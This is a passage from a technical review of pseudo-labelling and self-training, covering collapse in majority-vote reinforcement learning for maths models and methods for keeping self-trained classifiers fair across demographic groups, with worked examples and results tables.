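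Longer training can undo these gains. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the smaller Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 7,500 maths problems with majority-vote rewards. Accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, while the average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996, almost the maximum of 2. By the end, the model answered nearly every question with "1", which is the correct answer to about 2.4% of them.

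If "1" wins the vote slightly more often than other answers, training makes the model more likely to give it for every question, because the model uses the same parameters for all of them. "1" then wins more votes. A wrong pseudo-label is again reinforcing itself, but now across questions. The effect is mainly on the few tokens of the final answer, which changed much more during training than the reasoning did. In one example, the model correctly derived −5/3 and then answered 1.

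In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found direct evidence that wrong labels cause the collapse. In three Qwen3 models, pseudo-label accuracy declined before performance dropped sharply. When the team used the true answers to remove wrong pseudo-labels from training, performance stayed stable.

Self-training can also damage a model without causing a complete collapse. Ye and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the test questions themselves. Before training, it solved two of the 30 problems in AIME25, a hard maths competition, at least once in 16 attempts. Afterwards it solved none. Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on the previous year's competition, AIME24, rose from 4.4% to 15.6%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 30% to 20%. Voting had reinforced the model's common answers and removed some correct ones that it had found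 only occasionally.

Starting with a stronger model delays the problem. Qwen3-14B-Base improved from 76.3% to 79.8% on the team's validation problems before declining to 75.1%. Even in a version of the training that avoided collapse, taking 64 samples per question instead of 8 left the average score at 34.4% and made each training step take five times as long.

### Abstaining when the vote is weak

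Yan and colleagues give the majority answer a positive label only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. Otherwise no answer gets one. Their method also penalises rare answers that come from unusually uncertain solutions. They reason that when the votes are scattered, wrong answers are easier to identify than right ones.

With 32 samples per question, abstaining raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME25 to 26.9%, from 16.8% with ordinary voting. The average over five tests rose from 41.6% to 49.3%, but much of that gain came from Minerva, where ordinary voting got worse during training. On the other four tests, the average rose from 48.4% to 51.2%. For a smaller model, abstaining lowered accuracy on Minerva from 31.6% to 29.5%.

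A milder alternative keeps weak votes but makes the updates based on them more cautious. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels* proposes such a method, which matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 settings. Neither approach can detect a wrong answer that has a clear lead. In the two-answer example, the wrong answer has 60% of the votes and a 20-point margin, so it would pass both of Yan and colleagues' tests.

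### Checking answers with tools

Evidence from outside the model can overturn a clear majority. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) have a second language model translate each solution into a short program, run it and compare the result with the solution's answer. A solution that passes counts as several votes, usually five. Suppose 30 samples give a wrong answer and 12 give the right one. If 3 of the wrong solutions and 10 of the right ones pass, the right answer wins the weighted vote 52 to 42.

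On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 7.7% before training, 15.8% after training on ordinary votes and 20.8% after training on checked votes. It scored 18.3% when the votes were checked without running any code. Training on checked votes gave higher scores than training on ordinary votes in all 15 combinations of model and test, though often by only one or two points.

The checks are unreliable. For this model, the checker judged about 73% of solutions correctly, so extra votes worked better than discarding every solution that failed. A very weak checker made the pseudo-labels less stable than ordinary voting did. Reliable tools can help much more. On logic puzzles about characters who always lie or always tell the truth, training on ordinary votes lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while checking solutions with a logic solver raised it to 78.5%.

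### Masking the answer

Ye and colleagues still reward agreement with the vote but exclude the tokens of the final answer from the update. The model can then earn more reward only by changing the reasoning that leads to the answer. They also replace the all-or-nothing reward with each answer's share of the votes and refine those shares by having the model compare pairs of its solutions.

Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged 35.2% over nine tests with the full method, 32.6% with ordinary voting (at its best point before the collapse) and 35.6% when trained with true answers. Without the comparisons between solutions, the full method averaged 34.3%. The 14-billion-parameter model ended at 80.3% instead of 75.1%.

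A partial mask can also keep training stable. Training stayed stable when the answer tokens received a quarter of the usual update, deteriorated gradually at a half and collapsed quickly at three quarters. But masking doesn't correct the vote, so reasoning that leads to a wrong majority answer still becomes more likely. The Llama model still did worse on AIME25 with this method, solving one problem in 16 attempts instead of the original two.

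### Buying true labels for selected questions

Another option is to obtain true answers for a limited number of questions. *When Self-Belief Misleads* measures how useful a true answer would be by calculating the advantages of all the sampled solutions twice, once with the pseudo-label and once with the true answer. The larger the difference, the more the true answer would change the update. When the team chose questions this way, training remained stable and produced the largest improvement. Training still collapsed when they spent the same labelling budget on random questions or on questions chosen from the pattern of answers.

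That comparison required knowing every true answer in advance. The practical version predicts the difference instead:

1. A small classifier estimates whether each pseudo-label is right, using information such as the spread of answers and the length of the solutions.
2. The most reliable pseudo-labels stay in training, with weights that depend on their estimated reliability.
3. Among the rest, another classifier predicts which true labels would change the update most, and the developer buys those.
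4. Training skips the remaining questions, and the newly bought labels improve both classifiers.

With true labels for 20% of the questions, the method consistently beat ordinary voting on maths and logic, and its results were much closer to those of training with every true label. Unlike abstaining, it can learn to recognise confident mistakes, as long as some of those labels reveal them.

### Building labels from easier parts

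Pseudo-labels also become less reliable when a model moves on to harder questions. Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, studied ordinary pseudo-labelling without votes or reinforcement learning. They compared labels from answering a whole question directly with labels that the model built up by answering its parts. In one experiment, each round used questions with more reasoning steps:

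| Share of correct labels | Round 1 (2 steps) | Round 2 (3 steps) | Round 3 (4 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-billion-parameter model, direct | 28.9% | 21.6% | 24.3% |
| Same model, from parts | 44.8% | 42.3% | 49.9% |
| 9-billion-parameter model, direct | 53.2% | 44.7% | 46.1% |
| Same model, from parts | 65.2% | 66.5% | 70.5% |

The questions change between rounds, so the decline in the direct labels' accuracy doesn't isolate the effect of retraining. Labels built from parts can also become less accurate. When the task was writing chains of computer commands, 91% of these labels were correct in the first round, for chains of two commands, and 70% in the third, for chains of four. Only 8% of the direct labels were correct in the first round.

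The method needs a reliable way to divide questions and recombine the answers. Adding long numbers in blocks, for example, gives the wrong answer when a digit carries from one block to the next. On sums with 8 to 23 digits, final accuracy was 0% with direct labels, 33.5% with labels combined from the parts, and 93.7% after the team filtered out sums with such carries. Filtering and incomplete training data can also leave gaps in coverage. In the command task, accuracy was 88% when every command had appeared in the training chains but 46% when none had, even though the model had learned each command separately.

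### Unequal gains across kinds of question

These studies measure errors on test questions, not gaps between demographic groups. Some do report results for different kinds of question, and the gains are very uneven. Liao and colleagues give the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500 by difficulty:

| Difficulty | Before training | Ordinary votes | Tool-checked votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | 25.9% | 95.0% | 95.2% |
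| Level 3 | 36.3% | 85.0% | 87.3% |
| Level 5 (hardest) | 22.3% | 47.0% | 49.0% |

The model improved at every difficulty level, but the gap between the easiest and hardest questions grew from 3.6 percentage points to 48. Training on true labels might also have widened the gap, since the untrained model did surprisingly badly on easy questions and had more to gain there.

Vakada and colleagues also found uneven results behind their average gains. On an audio test, accuracy rose by 3.5 points overall. It rose by 15.1 points on questions about counting speech sounds but by only 1.4 on the rest, which is within the variation between runs. On a visual logic test, training corrected 77 answers but made 47 correct ones wrong. On a test of maths with images, the trained model answered "0" to all 49 questions about age gaps. This looks like the collapse onto "1", but limited to one type of question.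 It did not show in the overall score, which rose from 61.6% to 65.4%.

If a model's most common answer is usually right for questions in a standard dialect but wrong for the same questions in another dialect, training on the vote would widen the accuracy gap between the two groups of speakers, as self-distillation did between the two clusters of dog photographs.

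## Methods that protect particular groups

If training on a majority vote widens the gap between speakers of two dialects, a developer needs a way to tell the speakers apart before trying to narrow it. Balancing the Jigsaw comments required each comment's true group, whereas reparative sampling predicted groups with a separate model. Class rebalancing needs no group information, but it protects a group only if that group is also a rare class. Among methods that work without true group labels, *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey, distinguishes those that predict a named attribute, such as gender, from those that infer unnamed groups from the data.

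### Equal numbers of predicted men and women

*Fairness Without Labels* tested a remedy called pseudo-balancing on the task of classifying gender from faces, where the groups to protect were also the classes. After each round of labelling, the method keeps an equal number of confident predictions for men and women for retraining.

The test set contained 2,504 images, half of men and half of women, from All-Age-Faces, a collection of mostly Asian faces. The starting classifier classified 97.9% of the men correctly but only 48.6% of the women, a gap of 49 points. The team first fine-tuned it with true labels on FairFace, which has similar numbers of faces from seven racial groups. According to the paper's text, this left a gap of 26 points, but the accuracies in its table (95.4% and 79.7%) are only 16 points apart.

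The team then hid FairFace's labels and used self-training instead:

| Training | Men | Women | Average | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting classifier | 97.9% | 48.6% | 73.3% | 49.3 |
| FixMatch, threshold 0.6 | 96.2% | 57.7% | 76.9% | 38.6 |
| Same, balanced | 91.1% | 70.0% | 80.1% | 21.1 |
| FixMatch, threshold 0.9 | 97.4% | 54.1% | 75.7% | 43.2 |
| Same, balanced | 82.4% | 77.3% | 79.8% | 5.1 |
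| FlexMatch | 67.8% | 90.6% | 79.2% | 22.9 |
| Same, balanced | 89.6% | 77.1% | 83.4% | 12.5 |

Balancing narrowed the accuracy gap between men and women in all three comparisons. The smallest gap was partly due to a drop in men's accuracy, which fell by almost 16 points from the starting classifier while women's rose by 29. FlexMatch with balancing was about as accurate for women as the method with the smallest gap, and much more accurate for men.

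Even without balancing, self-training narrowed the gap relative to the starting classifier, so these runs don't show the amplification that the paper warns about. When the unlabelled pool contained only Black faces, however, FixMatch widened the gap to 55 points, and balancing reduced it to 45.

The 5-point gap may not be reliable. When the team used a smaller FairFace pool with equal numbers of men and women, the same balanced method left a 35-point gap. The paper gives one result per setting, so chance could explain much of the difference between the two gaps.

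### What balancing can't repair

Balancing discards some labels but doesn't correct any. Suppose a pool contains 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and half of the women are East Asian. The classifier labels all the men and all the other women correctly, but it labels 400 of the 500 East Asian women as men, so it predicts 1,400 men and 600 women. Balancing keeps the 600 predicted women and a random 600 of the predicted men, about 171 of whom are East Asian women. The training set then has 271 East Asian women, and 63% of them have the wrong label, down from 80% before balancing. Most of their labels therefore still train the next model to classify East Asian women as men. If the classifier also mistook 400 men for women, it would predict equal numbers of men and women, and balancing would discard nothing.

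The team's most extreme test used a pool containing only East Asian women. Balancing reduced FixMatch's accuracy there from 81.3% to 71.6%. The team attributes the drop to the starting classifier's poor labels for these faces, but the quota must also have lowered accuracy. Every predicted man in this pool is a mistake, so keeping equal numbers of predicted men and women makes half of the training labels wrong in every round. Without the quota, that share can fall as the classifier improves. But balancing raised FlexMatch's accuracy on the same pool from 56.0% to 71.9%, so the quota doesn't fully explain FixMatch's drop.

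Even when everyone's true group is known, the problem remains if the class labels are still predictions. Fair-SSL, a method for tabular data, starts with labels for 10% of the records and pseudo-labels the rest using one of four standard semi-supervised techniques. It then generates artificial records until every combination of class and protected attribute is equally common, and trains the final classifier on the balanced data.

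In the loan example from the first section, the classifier predicted that 28 of group B's applicants would repay, and 16 of those predictions were wrong. If these predictions were used as pseudo-labels, a method that generated more "group B, repays" records from them would be working mostly from people who default. For group A, only 5 of the 50 predictions of repayment were wrong. The two groups' labels would therefore differ greatly in accuracy even if the groups had equal numbers of records.

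### Consistency training with a weight for each group

Consistency between neighbouring examples can correct labels if most of the neighbouring labels are right. In *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization*, An, Che and colleagues (2022) apply this idea to each group separately. They consider a model trained on labelled data from one source, such as a hospital, and adapted to unlabelled data from another. Their method predicts only the class and requires each person's true protected attribute in the data from both sources.

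They define a group as people who share both a class and a protected attribute. Their main assumption is that each group is internally connected, so that any small part of it has many neighbours in the rest of the group. Wei and colleagues required this expansion across a whole class, a condition that fails if one group in the class forms an isolated cluster. Requiring it only within each group allows for such clusters, but the teacher must mislabel less than a third of every group, so the isolated group of dogs with 70% wrong labels would still have no guarantee.

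The theorem concerns a student that minimises inconsistency in its worst group while staying close to the teacher in all of them. It limits the student's equalized odds difference, which An and colleagues define as the average of the gaps in true positive and true negative rates:

$$\Delta_{\text{odds}}\le\frac{2}{c-1}\left(\gamma+\mu+c\,R_{\max}\right)$$

Here c is the expansion factor, γ the largest difference between the teacher's error rates in any two groups, and R_max the student's inconsistency in its worst group. The number μ limits how often the student may disagree with the teacher, and can't exceed the teacher's lowest group error rate.

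With c = 6, a perfectly consistent student and the largest permitted μ, the bound on the student's gap is 4 points if the teacher's group error rates range from 2% to 10%. That is half the teacher's gap of 8 points. If the teacher's rates range from 10% to 15%, the bound is 6 points, which is more than the teacher's gap of 5. The theorem guarantees a small gap when the teacher's error rates are low, but it doesn't always guarantee that the gap will shrink.

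In practice nobody has a fair teacher for the new data, so An and colleagues use the student from the previous epoch as the teacher. They also train an adversary to predict the protected attribute from the model's features, and adjust the features to make the prediction harder. The new component weights each group's consistency loss in inverse proportion to the group's number of confident pseudo-labels. If two groups have 1,000 examples each, and 80% of the first and 20% of the second have confident pseudo-labels, each accepted example in the second group counts four times as much. This offsets the difference in coverage but also multiplies the effect of any wrong labels in the second group.

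They tested the method on gender classification, with labelled faces from UTKFace, unlabelled faces from FairFace and race as the protected attribute:

| Training | Accuracy on FairFace | Equalized odds difference, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled faces only | 74.5% | 9.9 |
| With adversary | 74.4% | 9.8 |
| With adversary and FixMatch | 83.9% | 9.3 |
| With adversary and fair consistency, equal group weights | 84.3% | 7.7 |
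| With adversary and fair consistency, weights based on coverage | 85.5% | 5.7 |

FixMatch raised accuracy by more than nine points but barely changed the gap. Fair consistency with equal group weights reduced the gap by 1.6 points, and basing the weights on coverage reduced it by another 2.0 points. Both steps also improved accuracy slightly. The groups with the most consistent predictions were also the most accurate, which fits the theory. When the team altered images only by cropping and flipping them, accuracy fell to 77.3%, but the equalized odds difference was still only 4.3 points. On census data, a model trained on Californians and adapted to other states became fairer in most of them.

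If some true labels are available from the population where the model will be used, they can correct a biased teacher more directly. On artificial data where the model was given each example's group, the corrected loss from Shoham and colleagues outperformed the alternatives by a wider margin as the teacher's bias grew.

### Predicting who belongs to a group

Group labels are often missing, because photographs rarely come with them and privacy law restricts collecting them. In *Learning Fair Classifiers with Partially Annotated Group Labels*, Jung, Chun and Moon (2022) study data in which everyone has a true class label but only some people have a group label. When 10% of a set of face images had group labels, applying one fairness method to that 10% alone produced larger gaps between groups than ordinary training on all the images.

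They fill in the missing group labels as follows:

1. Train a group classifier on part of the group-labelled data.
2. Use the remainder to find the confidence threshold that best separates its correct predictions from its mistakes.
3. Accept predictions above the threshold as group labels.
4. Give everyone else a random group label, drawn according to the group proportions in that person's class.

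Random group labels in effect exempt uncertain cases from the fairness requirement. Suppose the loan model approves 60% of the uncertain applicants who would repay. If the method assigns these applicants to group A or B at random, the approval rate is about 60% in both groups, so they add nothing to the gap between the groups. Jung and colleagues prove this in general. They also show that, if the group probabilities are exact and the threshold is suitable, random labels distort an uncertain person's contribution to the gap less than the most likely label does. However, the method does nothing for people whose group is hard to predict, and they may be the ones the model serves worst.

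With 10% of the group labels, the task was to predict one of three age bands from a face, and the groups were four ethnicities. Compared with fairness training on the group-labelled images alone, the method raised accuracy by 8.2 points and reduced the gap between groups by 8.75 points. In a further test, the team added 73,377 FairFace images that had age labels but no group labels:

| Training data and method | Accuracy | Largest gap between groups within an age band, in points |
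|---|---|---|
| UTKFace, ordinary training | 80.3% | 39.0 |
| UTKFace, fairness training with true group labels | 83.5% | 25.0 |
| UTKFace and FairFace, ordinary training | 81.2% | 24.0 |
| UTKFace and FairFace, fairness training with predicted labels for FairFace | 84.4% | 19.5 |

Adding the new images alone reduced the gap about as much as fairness training on the original images had. Fairness training with the predicted group labels then reduced it by another 4.5 points.

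*FairSplit* (2026) offers independent support for withholding uncertain group labels. On a task using CelebA faces, ordinary training gave a demographic parity difference of 52.8 points. The paper's method, which trains with group labels, reduced this to 28.0 points when 30% of those labels were missing. The result was about the same, 28.3 points, when only 10% were wrong, and the improvement disappeared when 30% were wrong.

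The speech study *Mitigating Subgroup Disparities in Multi-Label Speech Emotion Recognition* compared true, predicted and inferred groups directly. The team created training sets in which one gender outnumbered the other by 20 to 1 within each emotion. They then tried four methods of reducing the resulting bias. The table gives averages over the four, with the gap in true positive rates combined across emotions:

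| Group information | Gap between men and women | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None, ordinary training | 0.278 | |
| True gender | 0.162 | 41.64% |
| Predicted gender | 0.198 | 28.78% |
| 16 clusters of similar voices | 0.222 | 20.05% |

The gender classifier was 94.4% accurate, and its labels gave, on average, roughly two thirds of the benefit of true gender labels. Reweighting with predicted gender cut the gap to 0.197 and lowered the F1 score only from 0.651 to 0.647. Discarding speech until the predicted genders were balanced cut the gap further, to 0.137, but lowered F1 much more, to 0.580.

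The clusters used no demographic information, so they could also help groups that nobody had identified. They reduced the true positive gap by 17% for race and 13% for age but hardly changed demographic parity. The recordings came from 91 actors performing emotions, and spontaneous speech may be harder to classify.

Clustering can also fill in missing group labels when only some examples have them. *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* (2026), which compresses a large training set into a few artificial examples, assigns each cluster the most common group among its labelled members. This worked fairly well on coloured digits when half to three quarters of the group labels were known, but less reliably on more complex images.

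*Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves by counterexample that a model can also be fair to predicted groups and unfair to the real ones. Suppose 50 people clearly belong to group A, 50 clearly belong to group B, and another 100 are ambiguous, half from each group. The group classifier assigns 50 of the ambiguous people to each group, so each predicted group has 100 members. A model that accepts the clear members of A and the ambiguous people assigned to B accepts half of each predicted group. But if the ambiguous people assigned to each group are half A and half B, the model accepts 75% of the real group A and 25% of the real group B.

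### When a fairness penalty stops self-training

A fairness method can interfere with the confidence threshold even when it uses true group labels. A common approach adds a penalty to the loss that grows with the difference between the groups' average predictions. In *Avoiding Structural Failure Modes in Tabular Fair SSL*, Liang and Li (2026) identify two ways this can go wrong when the model also trains on its own confident predictions.

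Suppose the threshold is 0.95 and a loan model predicts an average repayment probability of 0.7 for group A and 0.4 for group B. The penalty pushes these averages together, and it would fall to zero if the model gave everyone a probability of 0.5. No prediction would then pass the threshold, so the unlabelled data would stop contributing to training. Small changes to the parameters wouldn't help, because every prediction would still be far below 0.95. Liang and Li prove that around any such constant predictor there is a region where the pseudo-label loss and its gradient are both zero. They call this masking collapse, and only the few true labels can then move the model out of that region.

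The penalty also disappears if the model gives every applicant a 0.02 probability of repaying. The model is then 98% confident that each applicant will default, so every prediction passes the threshold and coverage is 100%. Training on these pseudo-labels reinforces the constant prediction. Liang and Li call a drift to constant predictions "trivial saturation". A developer who monitored only coverage and the gap between groups would not detect it.

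The penalty and the pseudo-labels can also push the same prediction in opposite directions. For example, an applicant from group A with a predicted repayment probability of 0.96 gets the pseudo-label "repays", which pushes the probability up, while the penalty pushes group A's average down.

Both failures appeared in experiments. On Adult, a fixed penalty weight of 100 reduced coverage to 2% and macro-F1, the average F1 score over all the model's outputs, to 0.15. On ACSIncome, a newer census dataset, a controller that adjusted the weight using only the measured fairness gap drifted to constant predictions for five of the six target gaps tried.

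Liang and Li's own controller, Online Primal-Dual Allocation, uses more information. It adds a second penalty, on entropy, to keep predictions confident, and sets the two weights from a total budget B and a fairness share π:

$$\lambda_{\text{fair}}=B\pi,\qquad \lambda_{\text{entropy}}=B(1-\pi)$$

After each epoch, the controller raises the budget if fairness has improved by more than random noise without a comparable loss of accuracy on held-out labelled data. It lowers the budget if the loss of accuracy outweighs the gain in fairness. It divides the budget between the fairness and pseudo-label penalties in proportion to their urgency scores, so if fairness scores 3 and the pseudo-labels score 1, fairness gets three quarters. The pseudo-label score depends partly on the labels' coverage and estimated accuracy. Each penalty always gets a minimum share.

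The following table gives macro-F1 followed by the fairness gap. The gap adds up how far each group's average predictions are from the overall average, so it can exceed 1. The groups are men and women on Adult and COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending, and nine racial groups on ACSIncome. The ACSIncome figures are ranges over five semi-supervised methods, and the others are for FixMatch:

| Dataset | No penalty | Fixed penalty | Controller |
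|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.184 / 0.383 | 0.171 / 0.123 | 0.165 / 0.113 |
| ACSIncome | 0.694–0.702 / 1.239–1.283 | 0.657–0.665 / 0.329–0.365 | 0.675–0.685 / 0.493–0.557 |
| COMPAS | 0.330 / 0.069 | 0.319 / 0.004 | 0.323 / 0.007 |

The controller avoided both failures but did not clearly beat a well-chosen fixed weight. On Adult, its gap varied more between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.076 compared with 0.016 for the fixed weight. But the same controller settings worked on all three datasets, whereas a fixed weight needs tuning.

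The scores on Adult are low because Liang and Li, as a stress test, had the model predict 23 outputs, including occupation, and applied the penalty to all of them. For income alone, the controller reduced the gap from 0.279 to 0.146 without lowering F1. A fixed weight of 10 reduced the gap further, to 0.082, but cut F1 from 0.675 to 0.485. Whether the same failures occur with images or text is still unknown.

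### Auditing a group with few true labels

Without true labels, a controller can measure the gap in average predictions between groups, but not whether a group's predictions are right. Suppose a model flags 30 of 100 unlabelled patients in group B as ill. If those 30 are exactly the patients who are ill, the true positive rate is 100%. If all 30 are healthy and 30 of the other 70 are ill, the rate is zero. The predictions, confidence scores and group labels could be identical in both cases, so only true labels for patients in group B can reveal the harm.

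A few labels allow only a rough estimate of a group's true positive rate. If 20 labelled patients in the group are ill and the model detects 12 of them, the estimate is 60%, with a standard error of 11 points, so a 20-point gap from another group could easily be missed.

Gao and Gronsbell (2026), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, combine such labels with a large unlabelled sample. Within each group, they use the labelled patients to fit a regression that predicts the true outcome from the model's score, its yes-or-no decision and other information such as age. The regression then gives every unlabelled patient i a probability m_i of being ill. If D_i is 1 for patients the model flags and 0 for the rest, the group's true positive rate is approximately

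$$\frac{\sum_i D_i m_i}{\sum_i m_i}$$

Suppose a group has 1,000 unlabelled patients. The model flags 200, whose average probability of illness is 0.6, and doesn't flag the other 800, whose average is 0.05. An estimated 120 + 40 = 160 patients are ill, and the model flags 120 of them, or 75%.

True labels set the level of the probabilities, so this method doesn't simply score the model against its own predictions. If only 40% of the flagged, labelled patients in group B are ill, the regression gives those patients an average probability of about 0.4, even if the model was 95% confident that they were ill. The averages match because the regression includes the model's decision. As a result, the estimates approach the correct values as labels accumulate, even if the rest of the regression is wrong. The unlabelled patients make the estimates more precise by showing how scores and patient characteristics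 are distributed in the group.

Gao and Gronsbell audited a model that detects depression from hospital discharge summaries, using 872 labelled and 28,766 unlabelled patients. Their method estimated the gaps in true and false positive rates between white and non-white patients with at least 43.5% less variance than using the labelled patients alone. The 872 labels therefore gave about as much precision as 1,540 would have without the unlabelled data. Neither gap was statistically significant.

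Filling in the outcomes with a poorly chosen method can be worse than using less data. One older method assumes a fixed mathematical form for the relation between scores and outcomes. In a simulation where that form was wrong, the method greatly understated the gap between groups, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true gap only about 70% of the time. When the labelled sample grew from 400 to 1,000, that share fell below 40% because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value.

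The newer method assumes that the auditor chose patients for labelling at random, either from the whole population or within each group. If doctors had labelled mainly the patients they already suspected were ill, the estimates would need to be corrected. The method also needs enough labels in every group. In a simulation with 100 labels, about 40 of them in the smallest group, its confidence intervals and those of the other methods tested contained the true gap less often than they should have.
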